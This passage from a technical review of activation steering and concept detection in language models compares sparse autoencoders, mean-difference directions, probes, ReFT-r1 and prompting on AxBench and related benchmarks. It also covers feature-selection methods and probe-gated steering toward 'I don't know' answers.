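| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The mean difference and the linear probe were statistically tied at detection, but the mean difference had more than twice the probe's steering score. The autoencoder results also show that detection performance is a poor guide to steering performance. In the basic version, the researchers used the feature whose description had supplied the concept. When they instead picked the feature that best detected the concept in the labelled examples, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

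The mean difference detected the concept as well as the probe did, unlike in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probably because this detection task was easier. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone was often enough to identify the concept, whereas a true and a false answer to the same question may share most of their words.

Prompting, which here means adding an instruction, written by a language model, that asks for the concept, was by far the best way to steer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran this baseline on the larger model and obtained a score of 1.079, against the original 1.075. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders' poor results are partly due to shallow automatic descriptions of their features. A feature can have its usual effect and still score zero if its description is wrong.

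### Choosing features by what they change

The main reply to AxBench is that the benchmark used the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes *input features*, which respond to particular tokens, from *output features*, which make particular tokens more likely. To compute a feature's input score, the paper takes the 20 tokens whose output vectors have the largest dot products with the feature's writing vector. The score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

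For the output score, they add a large multiple of the writing vector while the model processes "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. If its probability is p, its rank is r and the vocabulary has V tokens, the score is the increase in

(1 − r/V)p

compared with the unsteered model. This takes a single run per feature and no labelled data.

Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of the network most were input features, and in the last third most were output features. One early feature responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82. Strong steering along it made the model write "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The network uses this direction to record the word it has just processed, so pushing along it doesn't make the model write about primary things.

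Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger model and discarded features with output scores below 0.1.

| Method, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, AxBench's figures | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
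| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but much of this had appeared before they applied the filter. Filtering raised the score of their own unfiltered run by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The comparison with other methods also favors their method. Each concept in the benchmark comes from one feature, so discarding a feature removes its concept from the average, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts. Still, the results show that a brief trial of the intervention helps predict which features will steer. Removing features at random did not have this benefit in a separate test.

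*Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its subtitle that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. It tries strengths from 100 to 575 and chooses one for each pair of a feature and a description, because different features need different strengths. Prompting has no such setting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to choose them for steering. Features whose vectors were similar to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. The proposed reason is that a dictionary can split one property among several entries, so selecting only the highest-scoring entries may leave out useful ones.

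### When one direction is good enough

In AxBench, the best case for a shared direction is ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues designed to learn detection and steering together. During training, it computes the reading at every token and sets negative readings to zero. It then multiplies the direction by the average of the highest readings and adds the result to each activation. It adjusts the direction to raise the probability of text that expresses the concept, with a penalty on all but the highest readings. ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as the best probes and steered more than twice as well as the mean difference, although prompting steered better still.

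Training a vector for steering is not enough to make it steer well. The supervised steering vector was also trained to make text about the concept more likely, and it came last. Unlike ReFT-r1's direction, it had no fixed length during training, and Wu and colleagues say that fixing its length made it hard to steer with. It may have failed more because of how they trained and scaled it than because training for steering is a bad idea.

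Without such training, a direction between the filter and the mean difference can serve both purposes. For truthfulness in Llama, increasing λ from τ to 10τ lowered the AUROC from 0.960 to about 0.954 but raised the steering effect from 21% to 74% of the mean difference's. That drop in AUROC would matter little for most monitors. Persona vectors are mean differences, so someone using one as a monitor could instead give up some steering for better detection.

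An experimenter can also use one direction to decide when to steer and another to steer with. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA collection. They sampled each model's answers several times and computed the mean difference in activations between questions it never answered correctly and questions it sometimes did. Steering along this direction made the models say "I don't know" more often. Among wrong answers that the model did not repeat consistently, these refusals rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random direction with the same side effect. Among confident errors, which the model did repeat consistently, refusals rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points.

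Steering also made the models withhold some correct answers, so the researchers tried steering only when a probe predicted that the model could not answer. For the same loss of correct answers, this gave 29 points instead of 25 in Llama, 25 instead of 12 in Qwen and 17 instead of 15 in Gemma. A simpler rule, steering whenever the first word of the model's answer was uncertain, did about as well overall.
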